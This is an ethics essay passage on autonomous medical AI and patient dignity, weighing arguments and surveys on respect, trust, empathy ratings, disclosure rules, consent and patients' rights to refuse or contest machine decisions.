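1. Whoever makes an important decision about a patient should be able to give her reasons and should be open to hers.
2. An autonomous system can do neither.
3. No clinician considers her case, so nobody else does it either.

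The physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino divided clinical judgement into three questions, which Omeljančiuk and colleagues adopt: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. A patient's opinions have little bearing on what is wrong, since they don't change a measurement such as her potassium level. But what should be done depends partly on what she wants from her life, so anyone who decides that without asking her ignores part of the evidence.

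The man with cancer cannot change his diagnosis, but he may prefer three good months at home to five in hospital. He can still discuss that preference with someone if the app only reports the diagnosis, but he may never get the chance if it also books his treatment.

The argument is strongest for the ventilator. Suppose a woman scores 9 and the other patient scores 7, so the other patient gets it. Four of her points are for her kidneys, which failed years ago, and she has been on dialysis since. She could reasonably object that those points exaggerate how ill she is now, and that without them she would score 5 and get the ventilator. She may be wrong, since long-term kidney disease can also affect survival. But somebody ought to consider her objection before the ventilator goes to the other patient, and the software may have nowhere to enter it.

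The claim that software cannot respond to reasons was easier to defend when medical AI only graded photographs. A patient can now tell a language model that she plays the violin for a living, and it can recommend a drug that does not cause tremor. As far as her treatment is concerned, it has responded to her reason. It is harder to know whether the model's explanation matches how it reached the recommendation. The model may also be unable to make an exception to the company's protocol, in which case she needs a person with the authority to make one. A rushed doctor might not listen to her either, but the doctor could have listened, and she can ask for a different doctor.

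### Nothing at stake

Leo said in his October speech that AI systems have no body, feel neither joy nor pain and do not know from within what responsibility means. Avvenire applies this thought to medicine: an algorithm does not live through pain or illness, and a more powerful model would not change that. As an objection to letting software make life-and-death decisions, the argument goes like this:

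1. Whoever decides whether a person lives should understand what is at stake, and only a being that can suffer and die fully understands it.
2. Software cannot suffer or die.
3. Letting software decide therefore treats the person's life as something nobody needs to take seriously.

An implanted defibrillator is a counterexample. It monitors the heart of someone at risk of cardiac arrest and determines within seconds whether to give a shock. The patient's life depends on the result and the device has nothing at stake, but it would be absurd to call this an insult. The doctor who implanted it took the patient's life seriously. The potassium test can also be a matter of life and death, because a very high level can stop the heart.

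An implanted defibrillator serves only the patient who has it, but software that allocates ventilators takes a chance of survival from one patient and gives it to another. Many people find that troubling whether a person or a machine does it. Kant's distinction between price and dignity seems to forbid ranking lives at all, yet when two patients need one ventilator, someone or something has to choose. Having something at stake can give a person's decision weight, but it can also distort it. Hospitals write scoring rules partly so that an exhausted doctor does not have to choose at the bedside, where she might favour the patient she likes.

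The argument does support a more modest rule, that people who understand what the score will do to patients should write it, answer for it and be able to suspend it. This is close to what Leo's words about oversight require. The argument does not apply to the man with cancer, because the app did not decide whether he would live. The contemptuous doctor can suffer and die just as her patient can, but this has not made her take him seriously.

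### What patients may be spared

The drinker might well prefer an app, because software cannot despise him or grow tired of him. Barclay cites a researcher who found that the sick, homeless and poor regularly meet "rudeness, indifference, condescension, contempt, exclusion and vilification", in words quoted by BioEdge. However, software trained on doctors' notes can reproduce the contempt in them, and a humiliating sentence can hurt a patient even if nobody meant it.

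Software may also spare people shame. One of Utah's planned pilots will assess women's pelvic-floor problems by questionnaire, and some women will find it easier to describe incontinence on a screen than to a stranger. Ng cites the gerontologist H. R. Moody, who treats dignity as a network of meanings that includes self-respect, privacy and being treated as an individual. The questionnaire could therefore protect a woman's dignity by giving her more privacy and also damage it by treating her less as an individual.

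Avoiding shame is also different from getting over it. A nurse who hears about the problem without surprise can show the woman that she has nothing to be ashamed of. An app's calm reply does not show her what another person would think of her.

### Is a machine better than nothing?

A man with untreated tuberculosis coughs up blood, loses his job and comes to depend on his relatives. On Nordenfelt's account, these harms probably damage his dignity more than an X-ray program would. Omeljančiuk and colleagues oppose handing clinical judgement to machines, but they consider it a professional failure to refuse, without good reason, a tool shown to reduce errors. Horvath and Lorincz count better access for underserved people among the ways AI could make care more humane.

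This argument could justify machine care or only excuse it. Justifying an act means showing that it was right, while excusing it means admitting that it was wrong but denying that the person deserves blame. A nurse in a Tanzanian clinic with no radiologist needs no excuse for using X-ray software, because it is the best thing she can do for her patients. Whether the health ministry is also justified depends on why the clinic has no radiologist. It is justified if the country cannot afford to train enough of them. But if the ministry could have hired one and preferred to save the money, it cannot defend itself by saying that nobody else was available.

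The justification for using an automated system can also stop holding over time. Suppose a county with two dermatologists buys software that assesses moles, to shorten a six-month wait. The wait falls to two weeks, and when the dermatologists retire, the county does not replace them, partly because it has the software. Five years later, patients use the software because the county has no dermatologists.

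Even when a decision is justified, the clinic can still owe the patient something. If a clinic had no doctor that week and a man learned from an app that he had cancer, the clinic may have been right not to keep him waiting. It should still find someone to talk to him as soon as it can.

The argument from lack of access also assumes that machine care is worse than a clinician's care. If software misses no more melanomas than dermatologists do, and a patient would rather have her answer today, using it can be defended even where there is no shortage of dermatologists.

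### Machines for the poor, people for the rich

Nolla's app is cheaper than a visit to a dermatologist, so price already pushes poorer patients towards the software. In his October speech, Leo raised the opposite worry, that intelligent technologies might serve only a privileged minority, according to Mediafax's *Papa Leon al XIV-lea, avertisment privind inteligența artificială*. In a two-tier system, the poor would get only the machines, while the rich would probably also have a doctor to discuss the results with.

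Banning the cheap app would not get anyone an appointment with a dermatologist. If poorer patients previously had no treatment, the app narrows the gap in health, and banning it for the sake of equality would leave them worse off and help nobody.

But the arrangement can still imply that some patients' cases are not worth a person's time. Patients of equal worth can receive different care, provided the people who set up the system could defend it to those who get less. It might be adequate to tell those patients that there is no money for more doctors this year, but not that software is good enough for people like them.

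Two-tier care is also risky in practice because the people with the most influence over health care would rarely depend on the software alone, so they might not notice if it got worse. A health service can reduce both problems by using the same system for everyone who needs the same test. When an NHS hospital uses DERM for urgent referrals, it can send rich and poor patients home on the same terms, and a patient who never sees a dermatologist has no reason to think it was because of her income. Richer patients can still pay for a private appointment.

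### The decision and the way a patient hears it

In 2019 a doctor at a hospital in Fremont, California, told 78-year-old Ernest Quintana that he was dying, speaking over a video link from a screen on a wheeled robot. Although no machine had made a decision about Quintana, his family were upset and complained about how he heard the news.

In the reverse case, the software makes the same decision, but a kind, unhurried doctor explains it in person. This helps to sort the four arguments, because a complaint that disappears when the doctor explains the decision was about communication.

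The complaint that nobody recognises the patient mostly disappears when a kind doctor is present. For the man with cancer, a doctor's company would make a great difference, although the diagnosis would be the same. The complaint about data remains whenever the software lacked a fact that mattered, because kindness does not supply that fact.

The argument about reasons concerns both the decision and how it is communicated. A doctor can partly address it by explaining the ventilator score to the woman on dialysis, but a doctor with no power to change the result can only listen to her objection. The argument that the software has nothing at stake also concerns the decision, but it is persuasive only for choices that sacrifice one patient to another, and a better messenger would not help with those.

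Formosa and colleagues use a related distinction from fairness research, which separates respectful personal treatment, known as interactional justice, from fair outcomes and fair procedures. The distinction matters for experiments that ask people whether they felt respected, because a patient might feel respected by a polite app that never asked about a fact that should have changed its decision.

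## Do patients feel respected by machines, and do they trust them?

To test how patients feel when a machine decides about them, Formosa and colleagues described the same medical decisions to people and changed only who made them. They recruited 743 North American adults online, dropped 265 who failed attention checks, and analysed 1,191 responses from the other 478. Each participant imagined being the patient in two or three short stories. Some were about diagnosing an anxiety disorder, an eye disease or skin cancer. In the rest, the patient either did or did not receive a donor kidney or a ventilator. A "human healthcare professional" made the decision in some versions, and "an AI healthcare app" made it from the same data in others.

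After each story, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with five statements measuring dehumanisation, such as that the decision-maker was treating them "as if I were an object". They also answered four questions about respectful treatment, including whether the professional or app had treated them with dignity. Other questions covered trust, satisfaction with the outcome, and whether the decision-maker was appropriate. The table shows three of the average scores, with the human's first and the app's second.

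| What happened in the story | Dehumanisation (lower is better) | Respectful treatment | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient got a diagnosis | 2.50 / 3.17 | 3.69 / 3.39 | 3.69 / 3.23 |
| Patient got no diagnosis | 2.78 / 3.26 | 3.55 / 3.14 | 3.55 / 2.93 |
| Patient got the kidney or ventilator | 2.62 / 3.31 | 3.55 / 3.37 | 3.63 / 3.14 |
| Patient did not get it | 3.01 / 3.52 | 3.06 / 2.80 | 3.23 / 2.70 |

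The app scored worse than the human on dehumanisation and trust in every row. When it made a diagnosis, its dehumanisation score was 0.67 points higher than the human's, a fairly large effect for changing a few words in a story. But the app's average score was close to 3, the middle of the scale, which means participants were on average close to neutral about whether it had treated them as an object.

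Respectful treatment followed a different pattern. In the diagnostic stories, participants felt more respected by the human than by the app, and whether they got a diagnosis made no clear difference. In the stories about kidneys and ventilators, getting the resource raised the respect score by about half a point, while the difference between human and app was too small to be statistically reliable. This may be partly because people judge their treatment by its result. One participant wrote, "I felt treated with dignity and respect because I got a good result".

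A good result did not remove the feeling of dehumanisation, however. Participants who got the kidney or ventilator from the app were much happier with the outcome than those whom a human refused, but they felt more dehumanised (3.31 versus 3.01).

The participants' written comments suggest why. The most common complaint, made in 10% of all comments, was that the wrong person or thing had made the decision. Only 2% of comments were about a lack of human interaction. A friendlier app might address the second complaint but probably not the first. Human decision-makers also drew criticism. One participant whom a human had refused complained of being treated "as a number in an equation".

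The stories did not describe how accurate the app was or who was responsible for it, so participants had to guess. The researchers submitted their article in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, so few participants can have discussed their symptoms with software that replied in fluent sentences.

### What people think a machine will miss

In a series of experiments published in 2019, Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge found that people were less willing to use health care from a machine than from a person, mainly because they feared the machine would overlook what made them different from the average patient. The researchers called this "uniqueness neglect". People who thought of themselves as unusual were more reluctant. The reluctance disappeared when people chose care for someone else, when the researchers described the machine's care as personalised, or when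 the machine only advised a doctor.

Patients with serious illnesses also fear that software will make their care less personal. For *Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems* (2026), Sassi, Eickmann and colleagues interviewed 36 people at a German transplant centre about software that predicts whether a patient will lose a transplanted kidney within 360 days. Twenty-eight worried that treatment would become less personalised, and 29 worried about losing the "human touch".

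A large German experiment gives some reason to doubt that people who say this are always thinking about their own uniqueness. Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*, surveyed 3,030 people between December 2023 and February 2024. Each read about a hospital that used AI for diagnosis and treatment planning. The researchers randomly varied four features of the AI: whether it decided alone or doctors made the decisions, what it cost, how often it made mistakes compared with doctors, and whether doctors could trace and monitor its decisions. Respondents then used a seven-point scale to rate how likely they were to receive a diagnosis that fitted them personally.

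Describing the AI as deciding alone lowered this rating by 0.35 points. Describing it as making more mistakes than doctors lowered the rating by 0.74, although that description did not mention whether the AI took less account of the individual. Ratings of risk and general support moved in much the same way. Kühne and colleagues conclude that people form one overall opinion of the AI and apply it to every question. If so, someone who says a machine would ignore what is special about her may partly mean that she expects it to misdiagnose her.

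### Who decides, or how well?

The German respondents cared more about an AI's mistakes than about whether it worked without doctors. Their support was 0.41 points lower for an AI that diagnosed patients alone than for one that worked with doctors. Compared with an AI that made as many mistakes as doctors, support was 0.78 points lower for one that made more and 0.70 points higher for one that made fewer. Support fell most, by 0.86 points, when doctors could neither trace nor monitor the AI.

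Because the researchers varied these features independently, we can reasonably add their effects. An AI that decided alone but made fewer mistakes than doctors would have about 0.3 points more support than one that worked with doctors and made as many mistakes as they do. Even the 0.41 may overstate the objection to a machine deciding, because the AI that decided alone also gave patients the news itself, and some respondents may have objected only to that.

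The largest international survey seems to contradict this. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. About 58% had a positive view of AI in medicine, but 73% preferred doctors to lead decisions, even if the decisions were slightly less accurate as a result. Seventy percent would also give up a little accuracy for an AI that could explain its output.

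The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Patients who would accept slightly lower accuracy to have a doctor might not accept much lower accuracy. The survey also asked directly about doctors and machines, which encourages people to defend doctors, whereas the German respondents judged a package of four features, one of which was autonomy.

People may also care about who answers for the decision, which neither study measured. Kühne and colleagues describe a Danish study in which about 1,000 adults chose between imaginary hospitals that used AI. The most important feature in their choices was whether physicians were ultimately responsible for diagnosis and treatment planning. This result is compatible with the German one, because a patient could accept a machine's diagnosis and still want a doctor to be responsible for it.

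Having a doctor work with the machine may not be enough to raise trust. Guo and Chen (2025), in *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians*, ran an experiment in which 249 people evaluated consultations with an AI, a human doctor, or an AI working with a doctor. Average trust in the diagnosis was 4.78 to 4.85 for the human doctor, 4.34 to 4.55 for the AI, and barely higher, at 4.39 to 4.56, for the AI working with a doctor. Explaining the diagnosis improved people's evaluations, no matter who gave the explanation.

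The same experiment tested whether people prefer a machine when they might be ashamed. Half the consultations were about AIDS and half about heart disease, which is also serious but carries less stigma. Guo and Chen expected people to be more receptive to the AI for AIDS, since it would not judge their private lives, but they found no such effect. This is weak evidence against the idea that machines can spare patients shame, because the participants were evaluating constructed scenarios, in which it is hard to feel real shame about an illness. However, in interviews with people who had used a hospital chatbot, some trusted it more because it did not judge them, especially people from groups with historical reasons to distrust the health system.

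#### Patients who have a doctor to lose

The firmest objections to machines deciding alone come from interviews with patients. Maris, Koçar and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death*, interviewed 24 people with serious heart conditions in Germany and the Netherlands. They described four ways of deciding whether to implant a defibrillator, each giving AI a larger role than the last. Most participants did not mind AI calculating their risk, because they saw that as part of the doctor's work and already knew little about how doctors did it. They became worried when AI took an active part in the decision. The last scenario left the patient with the AI and no doctor, and all 24 participants found it unacceptable.

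These patients relied on doctors for kindness, but also to judge whether a recommendation made sense for someone with their circumstances and values. The transplant patients felt much the same. Thirty of the 36 trusted their doctor more than the software with final treatment decisions, six had mixed views, and nobody trusted the software more. Asked whether AI should make decisions about his treatment, a 71-year-old man replied, "Yes, together with the doctor, yes—on its own, no".

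The patients in both studies had a great deal at stake and a doctor they knew. Twenty-six of the transplant patients had received their kidney more than ten years earlier, so many had probably had years to find out whether their doctors deserved trust. Thirty-one of the transplant patients felt they did not understand the program, so it would be surprising if the group preferred it. A healthy 25-year-old who wants acne cream and has no dermatologist may feel differently, but neither study interviewed anyone like that.

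It is less clear whether illness itself makes people warier. In the international survey, 29% of a group of 199 patients in poor health had rather negative views of AI in medicine, compared with 5% of patients in very good health. But in the German experiment, people who considered their health worse than average objected less to an AI that decided alone. This may be because hospital patients know what they would lose without a doctor, while people who are unwell at home are more aware of how hard it is to see one.

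Many of these opinions may also be out of date. Busch and colleagues finished their survey in November 2023, and Keno Bressem, one of the study's senior authors, has said that attitudes may have changed as language models improved. According to Hellmich (2025), the team is running a follow-up survey with the same questions.

### Kinder in writing

When people compare answers from machines and doctors without knowing which is which, they usually find the machines' answers kinder. In the best-known comparison, John Ayers and colleagues took 195 questions that doctors had answered on a public internet forum and had ChatGPT answer them too. Health professionals rated both sets, judging 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers empathetic and only 4.6% of the doctors'. Patients can react the same way. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a 2026 review, describes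 a study in which 64 patients rated answers to 100 real medical questions. On a five-point scale for empathy, ChatGPT averaged 4.18 and expert physicians 2.70.

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies comparing the empathy of AI and health professionals. AI was rated significantly more empathic in 13 of them, and both exceptions were in dermatology. The average advantage was equivalent to about two points on a ten-point scale.

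The result is consistent, but it is mostly about how people judge short pieces of writing. The raters were usually clinicians, students or people standing in for the patient. They saw no faces and heard no voices, and 14 of the 15 studies used an unvalidated measure of empathy. The doctors on the internet forum were answering strangers for free, and a doctor seeing a patient in person would probably make more effort.

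Length may also explain part of the advantage. In one study of plastic surgery questions, ChatGPT's full answers scored higher than the clinicians', but its brief answers did not score significantly differently from theirs. A doctor with 40 messages to answer before lunch doesn't have time to write each patient three sympathetic paragraphs, whereas software can do so at almost no cost.

The machine's advantage disappeared in a trial at an emergency eye service. Patients read two explanations of their own visit, one by a clinician and one by GPT-5, without knowing which was which. *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording* reports that they rated the clinician's text 0.33 points higher for empathy on a five-point scale. They had similar trust in both texts and similar intentions to follow the advice, and those who had a preference split about evenly between the two.

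The difference is small, but it goes the other way. A clinician who has just examined a patient's eye may include a detail that makes the patient feel noticed, while a doctor answering an anonymous post has no such details. Such details could be a real example of what Longoni's participants feared machines would miss.

### What happens when people know

Patients often know whether they are dealing with a machine, but participants in blinded studies do not. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, separated the effect of an answer's wording from the effect of its stated author. They took 65 questions and pairs of answers from the Ayers study and showed each of 1,454 people one question with one answer, written by either ChatGPT or a doctor. They told some people that a chatbot had written the answer and others that a physician had, which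 was not always true.

| Who wrote the answer | Empathy if readers thought a physician wrote it | Empathy if readers thought a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Readers rated an answer about 0.3 points lower for empathy when they believed a chatbot had written it, whoever the real author was. But ChatGPT's answers scored about a full point higher than the physicians', so ChatGPT still came out ahead when both were labeled accurately. The results for trust were similar, with ChatGPT scoring 3.58 and the physicians 3.12 under accurate labels.

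The researchers also examined why ChatGPT's answers seemed kinder. Assistants who did not know who had written each answer found more reassurance and acknowledgement of the patient's feelings in ChatGPT's. The largest difference was that the doctors sounded rushed. Readers may therefore have been responding to the lack of hurry as much as to empathy, and a health service could give its doctors more time.

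The experiment probably measures the effect of the words better than the effect of the label. Ruben and colleagues excluded participants who could not correctly recall who had supposedly written the answer. The final sample included 476 people given the chatbot label and 978 given the physician label. If the groups began at similar sizes, the chatbot group lost many more people, and those who remained may have been the ones who paid the most attention to the label.

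The label can also change how people see a human doctor. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults fictional advertisements for family doctors. Some advertisements didn't mention AI, and others said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Any mention of AI made the doctor seem less competent, less trustworthy and less empathic. The average empathy score fell from 4.00 to 3.72 out of 5 when the doctor used AI for treatment. Participants were also less willing to make an appointment.

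These doctors used AI for decision support at most, so patients still had a human decision-maker. Even using AI for administration lowered the empathy score to 3.80, although handing paperwork to software does not make a doctor less kind. Participants seem to have reacted to what they associate with the word "AI". Kühne and colleagues describe a British experiment with 730 adults in which people were more satisfied with doctors who used a computerised diagnostic aid. Participants in that study were told that the aid listed possible diagnoses and recommended a test to rule out a serious disease. People may object less to a machine when they know what it is for.

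### Imagining a machine and meeting one

Google's AMIE is a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. In earlier tests, actors playing patients rated it above primary-care doctors on most aspects of a consultation, including empathy. However, the doctors had to type to the patients, which is not how they normally work.

The first study of AMIE with real patients in a clinic ran in Boston from April to November 2025. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, report that 100 adults chatted with AMIE in the days before an urgent-care appointment. Their general attitude to AI became more positive after the chat and was still more positive after they saw the human clinician. In interviews with 20 of them, many said they had been sceptical at first. They often described AMIE as empathetic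 and said it made them feel understood, without the pressure they sometimes felt in a clinic.

This is quite unlike what people imagined in the experiment by Formosa and colleagues, but the situations also differed. AMIE made no final decision about anyone, and every patient knew that a clinician would see them within days. A doctor also watched each chat over a video call, then talked to the patient to answer worries and correct mistakes. Patients filled in the survey after this talk, so some of their good feeling may have been about the doctor. The study had no comparison group, so it does not show whether patients would have found a person more or less empathic.

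Patients gave more neutral answers about whether AMIE was honest and trustworthy, and whether it would keep their information confidential, than about anything else. They seem to have enjoyed talking to it without being sure they should believe it.

#### How many people say yes?

People's choices are often better evidence than their survey answers, but there are few good figures on them. The Boston clinic had 1,452 urgent-care visits during the study. Only 140 patients agreed to take part, and 114 started a chat. The study excluded people who were pregnant, had a mental-health complaint or had no computer, among others, so not all of the others refused. But recruitment was slow enough that the researchers raised the payment from $25 to $50 halfway through, and participants were younger than the clinic's usual patients. The favorable opinions of AMIE therefore came mostly from people who had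 been willing to try it.

Other figures are higher. In the ACCESS trial, everyone offered the autonomous eye exam completed an exam, though they had already agreed to join a study. Kühne and colleagues cite a New Zealand survey of 438 people having their eyes screened for diabetic damage, in which 78% were comfortable with AI but most still wanted a clinician involved. Howcroft and colleagues report that more than 117,000 patients in NHS talking-therapy services have used Wysa, a mental health chatbot. That figure comes from the company, and it is hard to tell how popular the chatbot is without knowing how many patients turned it down.

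Surveys record what patients would like, but their choices also depend on what they can get. Someone who sincerely says she wants a dermatologist may still use a cheap app if the dermatologist has no appointments until March. For the same reason, high uptake would not prove that patients feel respected, because people also use services they dislike.

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from these differences in method. People who only imagine a medical AI have to fill in the details themselves, and many seem to imagine something cold. People who read an AI's words without being told the source often find them warm, and labelling the words as AI-written removes some, but not most, of that warmth. People who use a medical AI with a doctor nearby tend to like it more than they expected. None of these studies measured dehumanisation among patients whose own treatment was decided by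 an autonomous system without a clinician. That would be the most useful evidence, and the Utah pilots could collect it by asking their patients the questions Formosa and colleagues used.

### Can a machine be trusted, or only relied on?

Participants in these experiments who said they trusted an AI may have meant only that they expected it to be right. Many philosophers think trust involves more than that. Annette Baier pointed out in 1986 that we are disappointed when something we merely rely on fails, but can feel betrayed when someone we trust lets us down. A patient relies on a thermometer, but she trusts her doctor, in part because she believes the doctor cares what happens to her.

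Joshua Hatherley applied this distinction to medicine in *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2020). His argument goes roughly like this:

1. To trust someone is to rely on her and to expect her to act from a suitable motive, such as goodwill or a recognition that you are counting on her.
2. AI has no such motives.
3. Patients can therefore rely on AI, but they cannot trust it.
4. If AI takes over the doctor's authority on medical questions, relationships that used to involve trust may come to involve only reliance.

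Hatherley accepts that AI may be very reliable, but he worries that medicine could lose something valuable even as it becomes more accurate.

Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò replied that people can trust things other than humans. On their account, to trust an AI is to rely on it with little monitoring or control, which does not require the AI to have motives. A doctor who checks every suggestion a program makes relies on it without trusting it, but she trusts it if she stops checking because she has found it dependable.

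This describes the doctor well, since she could resume checking at any time. It fits less well for the patient of an autonomous system, who cannot monitor it. A man whose clinic has no radiologist relies on X-ray software without checking it, but he may be deeply suspicious of it and have no other choice. Calling that trust would hide the difference between confidence and having no alternative. Baier's distinction keeps that difference, but it may require more than many patients want, since someone who needs a potassium test probably does not care whether the analyser has any goodwill towards her.

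Philip Nickel suggested a way of explaining trust in AI without attributing motives to software. On the view he sketches, clinicians who trust an AI give it some discretion over a medical question, and the people who make and run the AI exercise that discretion through it. He was writing about clinicians, but the same idea could apply to patients. If an acne app prescribes the wrong cream because its company ignored a warning, the patient can reasonably feel betrayed by the company, even though it would be odd to feel betrayed by the app.

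#### What would justify relying on one?

Ryan, Sielaff and colleagues (2026), in *Community perspectives on health AI*, break trustworthiness into parts that include competence, reliability and fidelity, which means putting the patient's interests first. Tests can show whether software is competent and reliable, but fidelity is harder to establish. A program that renews prescriptions has no interests of its own, but its owner may earn more if it approves more of them. Patients therefore have to look for fidelity in the people who set the approval threshold and decide when to change it.

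Researchers ran five day-long online discussions about AI in health care with 159 people in Michigan, who heard from experts before giving their opinions. Participants hoped AI would make diagnosis faster and more accurate. They also wanted to know when their care involved AI, how it reached decisions, and who was responsible for it. Nearly half worked in health care, so the group may have known more than most patients about what to ask.

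A patient has good reason to rely on an autonomous system if the version she uses has performed well for people like her and someone keeps checking for its mistakes after patients go home. The people who run it should also face consequences if it harms her.

A patient can't inspect the software's test results or find out whether last week's update made it worse, so she has to depend on a regulator, a clinic or an independent evaluator to check for her. Relying on the machine then means trusting the people who check it. If they are competent and she can find out who they are, this is not so different from trusting a hospital to have hired a good pathologist.

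How much patients trust a system is a poor guide to how much they should. Brodeur and colleagues cite evidence that patients cannot always distinguish good medical advice from bad. A sympathetic tone makes this harder, because people tend to take warmth as a sign that someone is looking after them, even though warmth from software is no evidence of that. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone with an emergency to wait, a kind reply could make the advice more persuasive. A company could increase patients' trust quite cheaply by making its software sound kinder, without fixing any errors.

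## What are patients owed before and after a machine's decision?

Patients can't ask who checks the software that decides about their care unless they know that software is deciding. Brown and Yamoah describe three African countries where patients may never find out. In Tanzania, they write, nobody tells people screened for tuberculosis that software has read their X-ray, how often it is wrong, or how to ask for a person to check the result before they go home. In Zambia, researchers showed that software could detect diabetic eye disease and match radiologists on chest X-rays, but patients had no formal way to learn that a machine had produced their result. In Ghana, phone networks and health platforms run chatbots that ask about symptoms and recommend whether to seek care. Some people have no other source of advice, and they may not be able to tell from the screen that an AI is assessing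 them.

Brown and Yamoah relied on published documents and interviewed no patients. The nurse may have informed patients even if a study of accuracy never mentions consent. But their account is plausible, because they found no enforceable rule in any of the three countries that required anyone to inform patients.

Brown and Yamoah want someone to tell every patient, in her own language, that a computer analysed her data, that it works from patterns in other data, and that she can ask for a human review. Some patients, especially in cities, will guess that a computer is involved, but Brown and Yamoah object that relying on this makes a patient's protection depend on what she happens to know. A spoken sentence from a health worker would be enough, and they prefer it to a long consent form that few people understand. It would also require almost no resources, so a shortage of radiologists does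 not excuse leaving it out.

### "You are talking to an AI"

Utah has required some notice since 2024. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *How the Utah AI Policy Act Impacts Health Professionals*, the state's original AI law required physicians and other regulated professionals to disclose generative AI prominently and in advance, but not to get the patient's consent. A 2025 amendment narrowed the duty to high-risk uses, which include personal medical advice. Mental health chatbots have stricter rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025), they must tell users that they are not human before the first use, after any gap of more than seven days, and whenever asked.

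Under its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic must also give the patient its name and contact details, disclose that she is dealing with generative AI, explain how it will use her data and tell her how to complain to the state before the software discusses a renewal. She must acknowledge all this before she can continue.

That list does not include whether a doctor will look at her request. The same notice would be accurate in the pilot's first phase, when a physician approves every renewal, and in its last, when physicians see perhaps one in 20. A woman who types that her ankles have been swelling may wait for a call if she assumes a doctor will read it. If the notice had read "no doctor will see this unless you ask", she might have asked. HealthDay sensibly advises people offered AI care to find out whether a clinician reviews it, but the company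 knows the answer and could tell them.

### What consent can and cannot transfer

A patient's consent makes it permissible to do things that would otherwise wrong her, such as taking her blood. It can also transfer some risk to her. If a surgeon warns her of a 1% chance of nerve damage, operates carefully but still damages the nerve, she cannot complain that she never accepted the risk. The same is true of a woman who lets software assess her mole after learning that it misses five of every 100 melanomas.

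But she has accepted only the risk she knew about. She did not agree to a camera that nobody had tested, or to an update that doubled the miss rate. The clinic was still responsible for choosing a reasonable cut-off, since she had no way to judge it and could not have negotiated a different one. If the software misses her melanoma, the clinic still has to explain what happened, because she did not give up her right to an explanation by agreeing to a risk.

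The law does not clearly require this kind of notice. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about risks that a reasonable person in their position would think significant, and about reasonable alternatives. Glenn Cohen argued in 2020 that American consent law generally does not oblige doctors to mention that AI helped them reach a decision. That seems right when AI only supports a doctor's decision, since doctors do not list the textbooks they consulted either, but it is less convincing when no doctor decides. Most hospital patients in the 43-country survey wanted doctors to lead decisions even if this made the decisions somewhat less accurate, so many of them would surely think it significant that no doctor was involved.

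#### When the alternative is a long wait

Nolla estimates that the average wait for a dermatologist in Utah is 61 days and that 11 counties have no dermatologist, according to KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*. The company also says that only about 10% of the 100,000 Utahns with active acne ever see a dermatologist. Nolla sells an alternative to those visits, but if its figures are roughly right, many of its customers are choosing between an app and no care.

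Consent can be valid even when a patient has no good alternative. Someone with appendicitis has little choice about surgery, but her consent still counts. Philosophers usually distinguish a threat, which makes a person worse off if she refuses, from an offer, which does not. Nolla did not create the shortage of dermatologists, so its app is an offer.

A hospital that controls the queue is in a different position. Suppose it moves two dermatologists to its private clinic, then offers patients software today or a dermatologist in six months. The hospital has made the software hard to refuse, so it cannot fairly cite the number of patients who chose it as evidence that they were happy with it. Nonalgorithmic reports that Utah's draft law on clinical AI would stop hospitals from requiring anyone to use an AI tool as a condition of payment or coverage. That would not shorten the wait to see a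 dermatologist.

Patients with no other source of care cannot punish a bad service by leaving it. The fewer alternatives they have, the less their consent protects them and the more their safety depends on standards that someone else enforces.

### Refusing the machine

The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients should be able to withdraw from diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. They give three kinds of reason:

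- A physician helps a patient work out what she values and act on it, and an AI may not.
- AI systems can be biased and opaque, so a patient may be unable to tell whether one works well for people like her.
- She may reasonably worry about what AI will do to health care in the long run, and should not have to take part in it.

The last reason is the most unusual, because it would let her refuse even software that was certain to be right about her. It resembles a patient's right to stay out of medical research. But refusing software takes up a dermatologist's time that another patient needs, whereas refusing research has little immediate effect on other patients.

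The amount of clinician time needed depends on how many patients refuse the automated assessment. If a service assesses 10,000 moles a year and a dermatologist needs six minutes for each photograph, refusals by 5% of patients would take 50 hours of her time a year. Refusals by 60% would take 600 hours, and the queue would return. A service that promises a human alternative when few people want one could therefore find the promise hard to keep if more people refuse.

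The right to refuse a machine's decision is also weaker where no clinician is available to make it instead. A man in a Tanzanian clinic can decline to let software read his X-ray, but unless someone can send it to a radiologist elsewhere, he goes without a reading.

### Contesting the result

In a second article from 2020, Ploug and Holm argue that patients need to be able to contest an AI diagnosis, and that the purpose of an explanation is to make this possible. A patient needs to know what data about her the system used, what biases it may have, how well it performs, and how the work was split between the system and health professionals, but not how a neural network works. She could then point out that the software never received her family history, or that nobody had tested it on skin like hers.

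This is a sensible way to limit the demand for explanation, because a clinic can supply all four kinds of information even if nobody can say why the network gave her mole a score of 0.3. But the information may become harder to get in the United States. Nonalgorithmic reports that from 28 December a federal rule will no longer require certified health-record systems to disclose how their predictive tools were built and how they perform. Utah's draft would require hospitals to obtain those details before using a tool.

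A right to contest mainly helps people who receive bad news or a refusal. The woman on dialysis who loses a ventilator knows there is a decision to contest. A woman whose melanoma the software missed has been told she is fine, so she has no reason to challenge the result. She would gain more from a result that states the miss rate and lists the changes she should come back for.

### Is there a right to a human decision?

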